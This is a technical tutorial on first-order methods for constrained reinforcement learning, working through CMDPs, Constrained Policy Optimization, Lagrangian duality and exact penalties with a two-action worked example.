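# First-order methods for constrained reinforcement learning: penalties and Lagrange multipliers

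## The constrained problem and a small worked example

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separately measured cost within a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives only a reward, a number that scores the result of its actions, and learns by trial and error to earn high rewards more often. A warehouse robot might earn reward for each parcel it delivers and incur cost for each collision, and its designer sets the limit on collision cost. First-order methods train such a robot using only gradients. They subtract from the reward either a penalty for cost or the cost multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that is adjusted during training.

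### States, policies and the policy gradient

The standard model of a learning agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t the agent observes a state s_t, a description of its situation, and picks an action a_t. It receives a reward r(s_t, a_t), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy π, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. One run from start to finish is an episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Training tries to maximise the expected return

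J_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ],

where E averages over the starting state, the agent's own random choices and the environment's responses.

For a robot with dozens of sensors nobody can write the policy down as a table. Engineers use a neural network with parameters θ and improve it by small steps along the gradient of J_r, the direction in which expected return rises fastest. The policy gradient formula lets them estimate that direction from experience:

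∇J_r = E[ R × (∇ log π(a_0|s_0) + ∇ log π(a_1|s_1) + …) ],

where R is the return of the episode. Each term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. The agent runs a batch of episodes, weights the directions from each episode by its return, averages them and takes a step, so that actions from good episodes gain probability at the expense of actions from poor ones. The environment's transition probabilities do not appear in the formula, and the agent can learn without knowing them. Raw returns make the estimate noisy. Practical algorithms therefore usually replace R with an estimate of the advantage A(s, a), the amount by which action a beats the policy's average performance in state s.

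### A separate limit on cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit d. The expected cumulative cost J_c(π) has the same form as J_r(π), with c in place of r, and the problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

When the difference g = J_c(π) − d is positive, it is the size of the violation, and when it is negative, the cost is below its limit. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this model as the standard one for safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks built on it. By default, the cost in Safety Gym is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. With no discounting, J_c is then the average number of unsafe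 steps per episode.

Because cost has the same form as reward, the same policy gradient formula estimates both ∇J_r and ∇J_c. If an agent trains on the reward r − λc, with the same discount for both parts, its expected return is J_r − λJ_c. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason for the model's popularity.

Ray and colleagues object to replacing the limit with one number that combines reward and cost, r − wc, and training on it with an ordinary algorithm, because nobody can work out before training which weight w corresponds to a given safety requirement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already reported this problem with a simulated four-legged robot, which was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a safe region narrower than the circle. With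 a weight of 1 the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

A blended reward with a fixed weight also keeps rewarding the agent for reducing cost, however low the cost already is. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a level below which further reductions make the system no safer in any useful sense. The limit d marks that level.

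Even with a limit on cost, someone still has to write the cost function, and if they get it wrong, the agent can satisfy the constraint and still be unsafe. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, but conjecture that cost functions will at least carry over between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Someone also has to choose the limit d, and *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the tuning and prior knowledge of the environment this requires among the model's difficulties. Still, d is in units that a designer can discuss with an engineer or a regulator, such as unsafe steps per episode, whereas no one can tell what a penalty weight of 1 or 5 means until the robot has been trained.

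### What the limit promises, and what people call "hard"

The phrase "safety constraint" covers several different promises. Wachi and colleagues set out seven formulations in common use, and confusion among three conditions causes most of the trouble:

- The expected-cost limit of a CMDP, J_c(π) ≤ d, restricts an average over episodes.
- A chance constraint restricts how often things go wrong: the probability that an episode ever enters a failure state may not exceed some tolerated value q.
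- A ban sets that probability to zero, so that the agent never enters a failure state at all.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a limit of 25. Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the limit, but one episode in ten incurs four times the limit. Similarly, a policy can stay within its cumulative budget for an episode and still take an occasional unsafe action.

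A CMDP can still enforce a chance constraint, but the limit it uses may be stricter than necessary. Let the cost be 1 for every step in a failure state, without discounting. The probability of ever failing cannot exceed the expected number of failed steps, so a limit d = q on the expected count guarantees a failure probability of at most q. However, a policy that fails in 1% of episodes and then stays in the failure state for 50 steps has an expected count of 0.5. It would break a limit of 0.05 on the count although it easily meets a 5% limit on the probability. If every episode ends at the first failure, the count is 0 or 1, so the expected count equals the failure probability.

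Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the policy gradient formula still holds when R is any bounded score of the whole trajectory. If the score is 1 for an episode containing a failure and 0 for one without, the formula gives the gradient of the failure probability. They treat expected-cost and probability constraints as two cases of one problem, but stress that the two are not equivalent.

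A ban sets the limit d on expected failures to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an average cost of zero means that costly episodes have probability zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that designers usually set d above zero, and a positive average cost is incompatible with a ban. Enforcing a ban also requires knowing from which states the agent can still avoid failure, which is the subject of a separate theory.

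Deep-learning researchers often call the expected-cost limit "hard". In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe their goal as the best policy under a hard constraint, which they write as J_c(π) ≤ d. Single episodes may exceed d under this constraint. Others use the word more strictly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023), a hard constraint applies at each step of every episode, and the measure of violation does not let a low-cost episode offset a high-cost one. To tell which meaning a paper intends, a reader can check the problem statement for an expectation sign.

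### Occupancy measures

Seen through the right variables, a CMDP is an easy kind of problem. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s_0 = s, a_0 = a) + γ P(s_1 = s, a_1 = a) + γ² P(s_2 = s, a_2 = a) + … ].

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to 1. Expected return is the sum of r(s, a) over all pairs, each weighted by its frequency, divided by 1 − γ:

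J_r(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a).

The same holds for J_c with c in place of r. Both are linear in ν.

An arbitrary table of frequencies will not do, because the agent has to get to a state before it can act there. The frequency of being in a state must equal the frequency of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving from other pairs:

Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} ν(s', a') P(s|s', a'),

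where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. These conditions are linear as well. The whole CMDP is therefore a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which efficient solvers have existed for decades. The solution gives the policy directly, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out: π(a|s) is ν(s, a) divided by the total frequency of state s, and in states with zero frequency any choice will do, because the agent never reaches them.

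The recipe also shows that memory does not help. Suppose a policy bases its actions on the entire history of the episode. If we compute its occupancy measure and read off a new policy from that measure, the new policy depends only on the current state but has the same occupancy measure, and so the same reward and cost. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the proof.

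Linear programming requires known transition probabilities and few enough states to list. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 102 numbers describing its state and ten controlling its joints, so its states could not be listed. When a neural network represents the policy, the unknowns are its parameters θ, and the problem is no longer linear. Visit frequencies depend on products of action probabilities along the path to a state, and each probability is a nonlinear function of θ.

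*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) uses a small CMDP to prove that the set of acceptable parameters need not be convex, so two settings can satisfy the constraint while the setting halfway between them breaks it. For example, suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row and incurs a cost of 1 only if it takes the risky option both times, with a limit of 0.3 on the expected cost. A policy with risky probabilities of 0.9 and then 0.3 has an expected cost of 0.27, as does one with 0.3 and then 0.9, so both are acceptable. If each probability is stored as a logistic parameter, the usual choice for a network's output, averaging the two policies' parameters makes both probabilities about 0.66 and raises the expected cost to 0.44. Tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose between the two original policies keeps the expected cost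 at 0.27, because this averages frequencies instead of parameters. Much of the theory of first-order methods consists of proving results in terms of these frequencies, where the problem is linear, and then working out which results still hold for the parameters.

### The two-action example

The smallest CMDP that shows the main difficulties has one state, two actions and episodes one step long.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
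|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0 |

The cost limit is d = 0.3. A policy here is a single number, the probability p of choosing fast. Its expected reward is

J_r = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p,

and its expected cost is J_c = p. Reward rises with p, so the best policy uses all the cost it may. The optimum is p = 0.3, with reward 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44 and g = 0.

The best policy is random. Of the two deterministic policies, always fast has cost 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.7, and always slow is within the limit but earns 0.2, less than half of what the random policy earns. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always among the best. This is because the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner. A cost limit cuts through the solid and creates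 new corners along the cut, each on an edge between two deterministic policies. In the example, the solid is the line from p = 0 to p = 1, and the cut is at p = 0.3.

Maximizing a blended reward with a fixed weight cannot single out that point. With the reward r − wc, fast is worth 1 − w and slow is worth 0.2. The best policy always chooses fast when w is below 0.8 and always chooses slow when w is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, every p gives the same blended reward, so there is no reason to prefer p = 0.3. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general argument that if maximizing the blended reward for some weight were enough to solve a CMDP, a deterministic policy would solve it, but in some CMDPs every deterministic policy is worse than the best randomized one. The jump that Achiam and colleagues saw between weights of 1 and 5 looks much like this, though a neural network trained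 on noisy data can also fail for other reasons.

The example also shows how the three safety conditions differ. At the optimum, 30% of episodes have a cost of 1, more than three times the limit, but the policy still meets the limit because it applies to expected cost. If choosing fast counts as a failure, a chance constraint with q = 0.3 permits the same policy, since the cost is always 0 or 1. Banning fast forces p = 0 and gives a reward of 0.2.

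To train this policy by gradient, write p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for a single parameter θ. Then ∇ log π(fast) = 1 − p and ∇ log π(slow) = −p, and the policy gradient formula gives

∇J_r = p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.2 × (−p) = 0.8 p(1 − p).

The same calculation gives ∇J_c = p(1 − p). At p = 0.3, the reward slope is 0.168 and the cost slope is 0.21. Both are positive, so a step along the reward gradient always raises cost, and something else has to hold p at 0.3. Researchers use problems of this kind to compare algorithms. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, plots its method against an older one on a constrained choice between two actions. The acceptable values of θ in our example form a single interval, so it does not show the non-convexity of the acceptable set found in larger problems.

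With more than one state, the best policy can also depend on where episodes start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a one-step example with a left and a right state. An agent on the left may stay, for no reward or cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The average cost may not exceed zero. If half the episodes start on the left, the agent there can always move, because the negative costs offset the positive ones. If four in five start there, it must stay with probability at least 0.75, and if all do, it can never move. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. A CMDP may not, because low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, and the size of the offset depends on how many low-cost episodes there are.

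Random policies are hard to defend in some settings. For example, a company may not want to explain that chance determined what its car did. But restricting the search to deterministic policies can lower the achievable reward and makes the problem much harder to solve. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

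### Constrained Policy Optimization and the cost of second-order steps

First-order researchers most often contrast their methods with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced for neural-network policies. CPO keeps the limit as a constraint and solves a small constrained problem at every update, whereas a penalty method puts the limit into the objective.

The agent has data only from its current policy π_k, but it must estimate the cost of a policy it has not yet tried. CPO uses that data to compute surrogates, which are estimates of the new policy's reward and cost. The cost surrogate is J_c(π_k) plus 1/(1 − γ) times the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, taken over the states that π_k visits. Since the new policy will visit somewhat different states, the estimate is reliable only for small policy changes. CPO therefore confines each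 update to a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities have an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ from the current ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

For a step Δ in the parameters, CPO replaces the surrogates by straight-line approximations and the divergence by a quadratic one. With u the gradient of the reward surrogate and b that of the cost surrogate, the update solves

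maximise uᵀΔ subject to g + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

H is the Fisher information matrix, which provides the second-order information by measuring how sharply the action probabilities respond to each pair of parameters. The solution is Δ = (1/ζ) H⁻¹(u − λb), where λ and ζ come from solving a much smaller problem at each update. If no step in the trust region satisfies the linearised limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and moves only to reduce cost.

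In the two-action example, take p = 0.2 and δ = 0.01. The policy is below the cost limit, with g = −0.1. The cost gradient and H, which is a single number here, are both 0.16. The linearised limit would let θ rise by 0.625, but the trust region allows only 0.354, which takes the policy to p = 0.263. At the next update, the linearised limit is tighter than the trust region and allows a rise of 0.193. This takes the policy to p = 0.3017, slightly over the cost limit, because the true cost curves upward above its linear approximation. CPO guards against such errors with a line search, which shortens the step until the surrogate cost is back within the limit.

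Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far one update, computed without these approximations, can exceed the cost limit. The new policy's cost is at most d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)², where ε_c is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows an excess of about 1,400 times ε_c, so evidence that CPO works in practice has to come from experiments.

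H demands the most computation because it has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. For a network with ten million parameters, it would have 100 trillion entries. CPO avoids storing or inverting H by approximating H⁻¹u and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, but this still requires repeated multiplications at every update. Zhang and colleagues list other problems: the approximations produce policies that only nearly satisfy the limit, several constraints require an extra inner optimisation, and recovering from a bad step takes additional data. A first-order method needs only the two gradients u and b. It combines them into one direction and passes that to a standard neural network optimiser.

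The experimental results are mixed. In the original tests, CPO held cost close to the limit, while a baseline that gradually adjusted a multiplier sometimes exceeded the limit during training. Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, compared the methods on 18 Safety Gym tasks, measuring each against unconstrained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a first-order algorithm. CPO kept 78% of unconstrained PPO's return but also 59% of its excess cost. PPO with a learned multiplier cut the excess cost to under 3% but kept only 24% of the return. Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that broke its limit below any agent that met it. By that rule the simpler multiplier method did better, though it earned much less reward.

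## Lagrange multipliers and what duality guarantees

In the Safety Gym comparison, the method with a learned multiplier used it to weight cost against reward and adjusted it during training. Duality theory shows that, with the right multiplier, the unconstrained problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. It also gives an upper bound on that multiplier. Getting a policy from the multiplier takes a further step, which researchers have often overlooked.

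### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The Lagrangian of a CMDP is the reward minus the priced violation:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is the expected return on the reward r − λc plus the constant λd, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. If there are several costs, each has its own multiplier, and the Lagrangian subtracts the sum of the violations weighted by their multipliers.

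The constrained problem can be viewed as a game in which one player picks a policy to maximize L, and an opponent then picks λ to minimize it. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can raise λ without bound and drive L to minus infinity. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J_r(π). The policy player therefore does best by choosing the constrained optimum π*.

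The dual problem reverses the order of play. The opponent names a price, and the policy player responds with the best policy for that price. The value of L that results is the dual function,

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ),

and the opponent looks for the price λ* that makes it smallest. D(λ) never falls below J_r(π*), because π* is always available as a response and has g ≤ 0. The difference between D(λ*) and J_r(π*) is the duality gap. For each policy L is a straight line in λ, and D is the upper edge of all these lines, so D is convex even when the original problem is not. It has one variable per constraint, however many parameters the policy has.

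In the two-action example,

L = 0.2 + 0.8p − λ(p − 0.3) = 0.2 + 0.3λ + (0.8 − λ)p.

When λ < 0.8, the coefficient of p is positive, so the best response is p = 1 and D(λ) = 1 − 0.7λ. When λ > 0.8, the best response is p = 0 and D(λ) = 0.2 + 0.3λ.

| Price λ | Best response | Violation g | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | always fast | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | always fast | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | any p | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.44 |
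| 0.9 | always slow | −0.3 | 0.47 |
| 1.2 | always slow | −0.3 | 0.56 |

The minimum of D is 0.44, at λ* = 0.8. This minimum equals the best reward under the limit, so the duality gap is zero. The slope of D is the negative of the best response's constraint violation. To descend D, an algorithm therefore raises λ when the best response exceeds the limit and lowers λ when the response is below it.

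### The KKT conditions

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe how an optimal policy and its price fit together:

- The policy meets the limit: g ≤ 0.
- The price is not negative: λ* ≥ 0.
- Complementary slackness holds: λ*g = 0, so the price is positive only if the policy uses its whole cost budget.
- Stationarity holds: ∇J_r = λ*∇J_c, so no small change in the policy's parameters raises L to first order.

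At p = 0.3, the example has a reward slope of 0.168 and a cost slope of 0.21. Their ratio is 0.8, the same multiplier as before. If the limit were 1.2, even always choosing fast would keep the cost below it, so the multiplier would be zero by complementary slackness.

The two slopes are 0.8p(1 − p) and p(1 − p), so at λ = 0.8 stationarity holds for every p. Complementary slackness then selects p = 0.3, because λ is positive and g must therefore be zero. Any solution of the KKT conditions is optimal when the problem is a linear programme over occupancy measures, but for a neural network the conditions are only local, and a policy that satisfies them may be far from the best one.

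### Why the gap is zero

Every linear programme has a dual programme with one variable for each constraint. In the programme over occupancy measures, let λ belong to the cost limit and V(s) to the condition that balances arrivals and visits in state s. After rescaling, the dual programme is to

minimise Σ_s ρ(s) V(s) + λd
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s, a) V(s') for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

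For a given λ, the smallest V(s) that satisfies these inequalities is the best return obtainable from state s on the reward r − λc, so the quantity to minimise is D(λ). In the two-action example, the programme is to minimise V + 0.3λ subject to V ≥ 1 − λ and V ≥ 0.2, which gives the two lines found above. A linear programme with a finite optimum has the same optimal value as its dual. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions therefore has no duality gap if some policy meets the limit. Altman (1998) proved a corresponding result for countably many states, under additional conditions, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*.

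*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for problems with continuous states and actions, such as those in robotics, if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. The theorem applies to optimisation over all randomised policies.

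Their argument concerns J*(x), the best reward achievable when the cost limit is x. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in these measures, so that policy has the average reward and the average cost of the original two. The graph of J* therefore never falls below the straight line between two of its points, which means J* is concave.

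Zero gap then follows from a picture. Sorting policies by their cost gives

D(λ) = max over x of [ J*(x) − λ(x − d) ].

This is the height, at x = d, of the lowest line of slope λ that stays on or above the graph of J*. A concave graph has a line that touches it at d without crossing it. The slope of that line is λ*, and its height at d is J*(d). Slater's condition keeps d away from the edge of the achievable costs, where the touching line could be vertical.

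The picture also shows that λ* is the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is relaxed. In the example, J*(x) = 0.2 + 0.8x for limits up to 1, so λ* is 0.8 at a limit of 0.3, and relaxing that limit to 0.4 raises the best reward by 0.08.

The result fails without averaging. If the agent may use only deterministic policies, J* in the example is 0.2 for limits below 1 and 1 for limits of 1 or more. The dual function does not change, because its best responses were already deterministic, so its minimum is still 0.44. The best permitted policy earns 0.2, which leaves a duality gap of 0.24.

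A duality gap can also appear when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability lies between two bounds and the policy must do well in the worst case. The gap is positive and closes when the bounds coincide. Worst-case returns are not linear in a single occupancy measure, so the averaging argument no longer applies.

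### The price of a neural network

A neural network cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues call a parameterised class ε-universal if it can approximate any policy so closely that, in every state, the absolute differences in action probability add up to at most ε. They show that the minimum of the dual function over such a class is at most J*(d), and that it falls short by no more than

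(B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε / (1 − γ).

Here B_r and B_c are the largest absolute reward and cost in a single step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. The paper's proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when it converts visit frequencies to returns. With that factor restored, the error is of order ε/(1 − γ)², and the limit that defines λ_ε is correspondingly tighter.

The correction matters for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the corrected error is at least 100 B_r, which is as large as any possible return, so the bound gives no useful guarantee even for a network that matches every policy to within 1% in every state. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that most networks in use are not universal in their sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a single bell curve over steering angles cannot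 represent an even split between left and right.

One test of the theory used a grid with a short route over an unsafe bridge and a detour over a safe one. The constraint was to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm computed the exact optimal policy for each multiplier value, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy gradient step per multiplier value, the gap shrank more slowly. Merging neighbouring cells, so that the policy had to act the same way in all of them, widened the gap, and with very coarse merging the agent could not learn a successful policy. The task hardly tests randomisation, though, because a policy that always takes the safe bridge loses only about a hundredth of the shorter route's advantage.

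### How large the multiplier can be

Slater's condition also gives a bound on λ*, which *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* derives in a few lines. Let π̄ be a strictly safe policy, with J_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some margin ξ > 0. It is one possible response to the price λ*, so

J_r(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ*(d − J_c(π̄)) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ*ξ.

Rearranging gives

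λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄)) / ξ.

In the example, always choosing slow earns 0.2 with a margin of 0.3, so the bound is (0.44 − 0.2)/0.3 = 0.8, which equals λ*. On the graph of J*, the bound is the slope of the line from the safe policy's cost and reward to the constrained optimum. Because J* is concave, that line is at least as steep as the tangent at d. The two lines coincide here because J* is linear for limits up to 1. If J* curves, or if the safe policy earns less than it could at its cost, the bound is usually larger than λ*.

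The range of the optimal reward is often known in advance, even when its value is not. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ), so with γ = 0.99 and a margin of ξ = 5, λ* is at most 20. An algorithm can restrict its search to that interval. The bound goes to infinity as the margin shrinks to zero. If the example's limit were zero, no policy would satisfy the constraint with any margin. The duality gap would still be zero, but every multiplier from 0.8 upwards would be optimal, so λ* would have no upper bound.

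### Why the right price may not find the right policy

A fixed weight can fail even when it equals the optimal multiplier. In the example, the Lagrangian at λ* = 0.8 is 0.44 for every p, so an algorithm that maximises it may return the always-fast or always-slow policy instead of the constrained optimum.

Solving the unconstrained problem with the multiplier fixed at λ* gives the optimal value of the constrained problem, but not necessarily an optimal policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every constrained optimum maximises L at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too. The literature often overlooks this. For example, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) states that if λ* is known, solving the unconstrained problem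 with that multiplier is equivalent to solving the constrained one.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins the same amount on average, but only the uniform strategy cannot be exploited. In the example, the policy with p = 0.4 is a best response to λ = 0.8, but it gives L = 0.52 − 0.1λ, which the opponent can lower by raising λ. L does not depend on λ only when p = 0.3.

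The opponent's best choice of λ changes just as abruptly. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so if λ is capped, the best choice is zero when the cost is below the limit and the cap when the cost is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this bang-bang switching and adds terms to the multiplier's objective to make the response continuous.

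Convergence of the dual value does not guarantee that the policy converges. Paternain and colleagues wrote in 2019 that dual methods converge to the optimal solution, but their theorem bounds the dual value D(λ), not the reward and cost of the final policy. In the example, λ can settle very close to 0.8 while the policy keeps jumping between always fast and always slow. The same four researchers wrote in their 2021 paper that dual methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy.

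A fixed multiplier works when the best response to it is unique. Suppose the agent first sees a number s, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and choosing fast earns 1 − s more reward than choosing slow but incurs a cost of 1. If expected cost is limited to 0.3, the best policy is to choose fast when s is below 0.3. With a multiplier of 0.7, choosing fast is worthwhile exactly when 1 − s exceeds 0.7, so the best response is the same policy. A small change in the multiplier changes the decision in only a small fraction of states.

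This policy is deterministic, as expected from a more general theorem. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that a deterministic optimal policy exists if neither the starting distribution nor the transitions put positive probability on any single state. But such a policy may not be the only best response. If s had no effect on rewards in the two-action example, choosing fast when s is below 0.3 would be optimal, but every other rule would score just as well at λ* = 0.8.

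Even in simulated robot tasks, where states are continuous, a carefully chosen fixed multiplier can leave the cost well away from the limit. Spoor and colleagues trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and chose the best one for each task and limit. On four navigation tasks with a limit of 25, the chosen multipliers gave average costs of 4.75, 14.11, 25.48 and 28.05. When gradient steps adjusted the multiplier during training, the costs ranged from 19.94 to 26.73. The coarse grid of multipliers and the noise of training may account for much of the gap from the limit, so the experiment does not show how often ties occur in such tasks.

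### Remedies, and a policy that reads the multiplier

Once λ* is known, one remedy is to choose at random between best responses with costs above and below the limit. In the example, this means choosing the always-fast policy with probability 0.3 and the always-slow policy otherwise. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, report that K + 1 deterministic policies are enough for a problem with K constraints, so a single cost limit needs only two. Lu and colleagues instead add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, which makes the best response unique and removes the kink in D. Exact penalties apply only to cost above the limit, so they give no bonus for staying below it.

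Calvo-Fullana and colleagues build the policy's switching into their method. They measure reward and cost as long-run averages per step instead of discounted sums, so d here limits the average cost per step. They train a policy π(a|s, λ) that takes the multiplier λ as an additional input. The algorithm samples many values of λ along with many states and trains on the reward r − λ(c − d), using any standard reinforcement learning method. If training succeeds, the policy responds optimally to every multiplier in the sampled range. The algorithm does not adapt λ during this phase.

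The adaptation happens when the agent is deployed. Starting from λ_0 = 0, the agent follows π(a|s, λ_k) for an epoch of T_0 steps, measures its average cost over that epoch, and updates the price:

λ_{k+1} = max{ 0, λ_k + η (average cost in epoch k − d) },

where η is a step size. With several constraints, each price has its own update.

The guarantee assumes that Slater's condition holds, that the size of c − d is at most B, and that each epoch's average cost is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost. Under these assumptions, the long-run average cost is within the limit with probability one, and the expected long-run reward is no more than ηB²/2 below the optimum. An appendix replaces the unbiasedness assumption with sufficiently long epochs and a further condition on the dual function.

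The guarantee about cost follows from the update rule. Each epoch adds η times its excess cost over d to λ, so a lasting average excess would make λ grow without limit. Slater's condition prevents this, because when λ is large the best response has a cost below d, and the update then lowers λ.

For the reward, write g_k for the violation in epoch k. Squaring the update gives

λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k g_k + η²B².

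Summing this over many epochs shows that the long-run average of λ_k g_k is at least −ηB²/2. Each policy is a best response, so its reward is D(λ_k) + λ_k g_k, and D(λ_k) is at least the constrained optimum. The long-run average reward is therefore at most ηB²/2 below the constrained optimum.

In the two-action example, let each epoch be one episode and set η = 0.1. A fast episode raises λ by 0.07 and a slow one lowers it by 0.03. The agent first chooses fast twelve times, which takes λ from 0 to 0.84. It then repeats a cycle of ten episodes, three fast and seven slow, with an average cost of 0.3 and an average reward of 0.44. This is the constrained optimum, and the agent reaches it without choosing actions at random. Memory cannot improve on the best random policy, but here it replaces randomness because, apart from the floor at zero, λ is η times the net amount by which past costs have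 exceeded the limit.

The first twelve episodes exceed the budget by 8.4 units in total. Later episodes never offset this excess, but it becomes negligible when averaged over enough episodes. Starting at λ_0 = 0.8 would avoid it, so knowing λ* is still useful. But whatever the initial multiplier, the constraint limits only the long-run average, not each episode.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. At the optimal multipliers, every policy scores equally well, as in the two-action example. The augmented agent switched between staying in a region and leaving it. The share of time it spent in the region they plotted averaged exactly one third, although no single stretch matched the target exactly. In a larger test with four regions and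 continuous positions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the required shares of time. They set the main reward to zero in that test, so it did not check the claim of near-optimal reward.

An ordinary primal-dual method, which takes one policy gradient step for each multiplier step, also met the requirements on average in the small task. However, λ passed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, and the policy changed only at about 390,000 because it had to relearn the best response. During that delay, λ kept rising and the shortfall grew. The augmented policy has already learned both responses and can switch at once, but its training has to cover a range of λ values, and the agent has to keep measuring its constraint cost and updating λ for as long as it operates.

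## When a finite penalty gives the constrained optimum

Even at its optimal value, a Lagrange multiplier can fail to determine the policy, because the Lagrangian rewards staying under the limit at the same rate as it penalises exceeding it. An exact penalty penalises exceeding the limit without rewarding staying under it. With a large enough finite coefficient, maximising the penalised reward gives the constrained optimum.

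### A charge for violation only

The penalised objective is

F_κ(π) = J_r(π) − κ max(0, J_c(π) − d),

with a coefficient κ > 0. If there are several cost limits, the penalty is κ times the sum of the violations. Above the limit, it equals a Lagrangian term with λ = κ. Below the limit, the two differ. In the two-action example, always choosing slow gives g = −0.3. With κ = λ = 1, the Lagrangian adds 0.3 to that policy's reward and the penalty adds nothing.

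In the game from the previous section, if the opponent's multiplier is capped at κ, the lowest value of L it can reach against a policy π is F_κ(π). Maximising F_κ therefore means choosing the best policy against this opponent.

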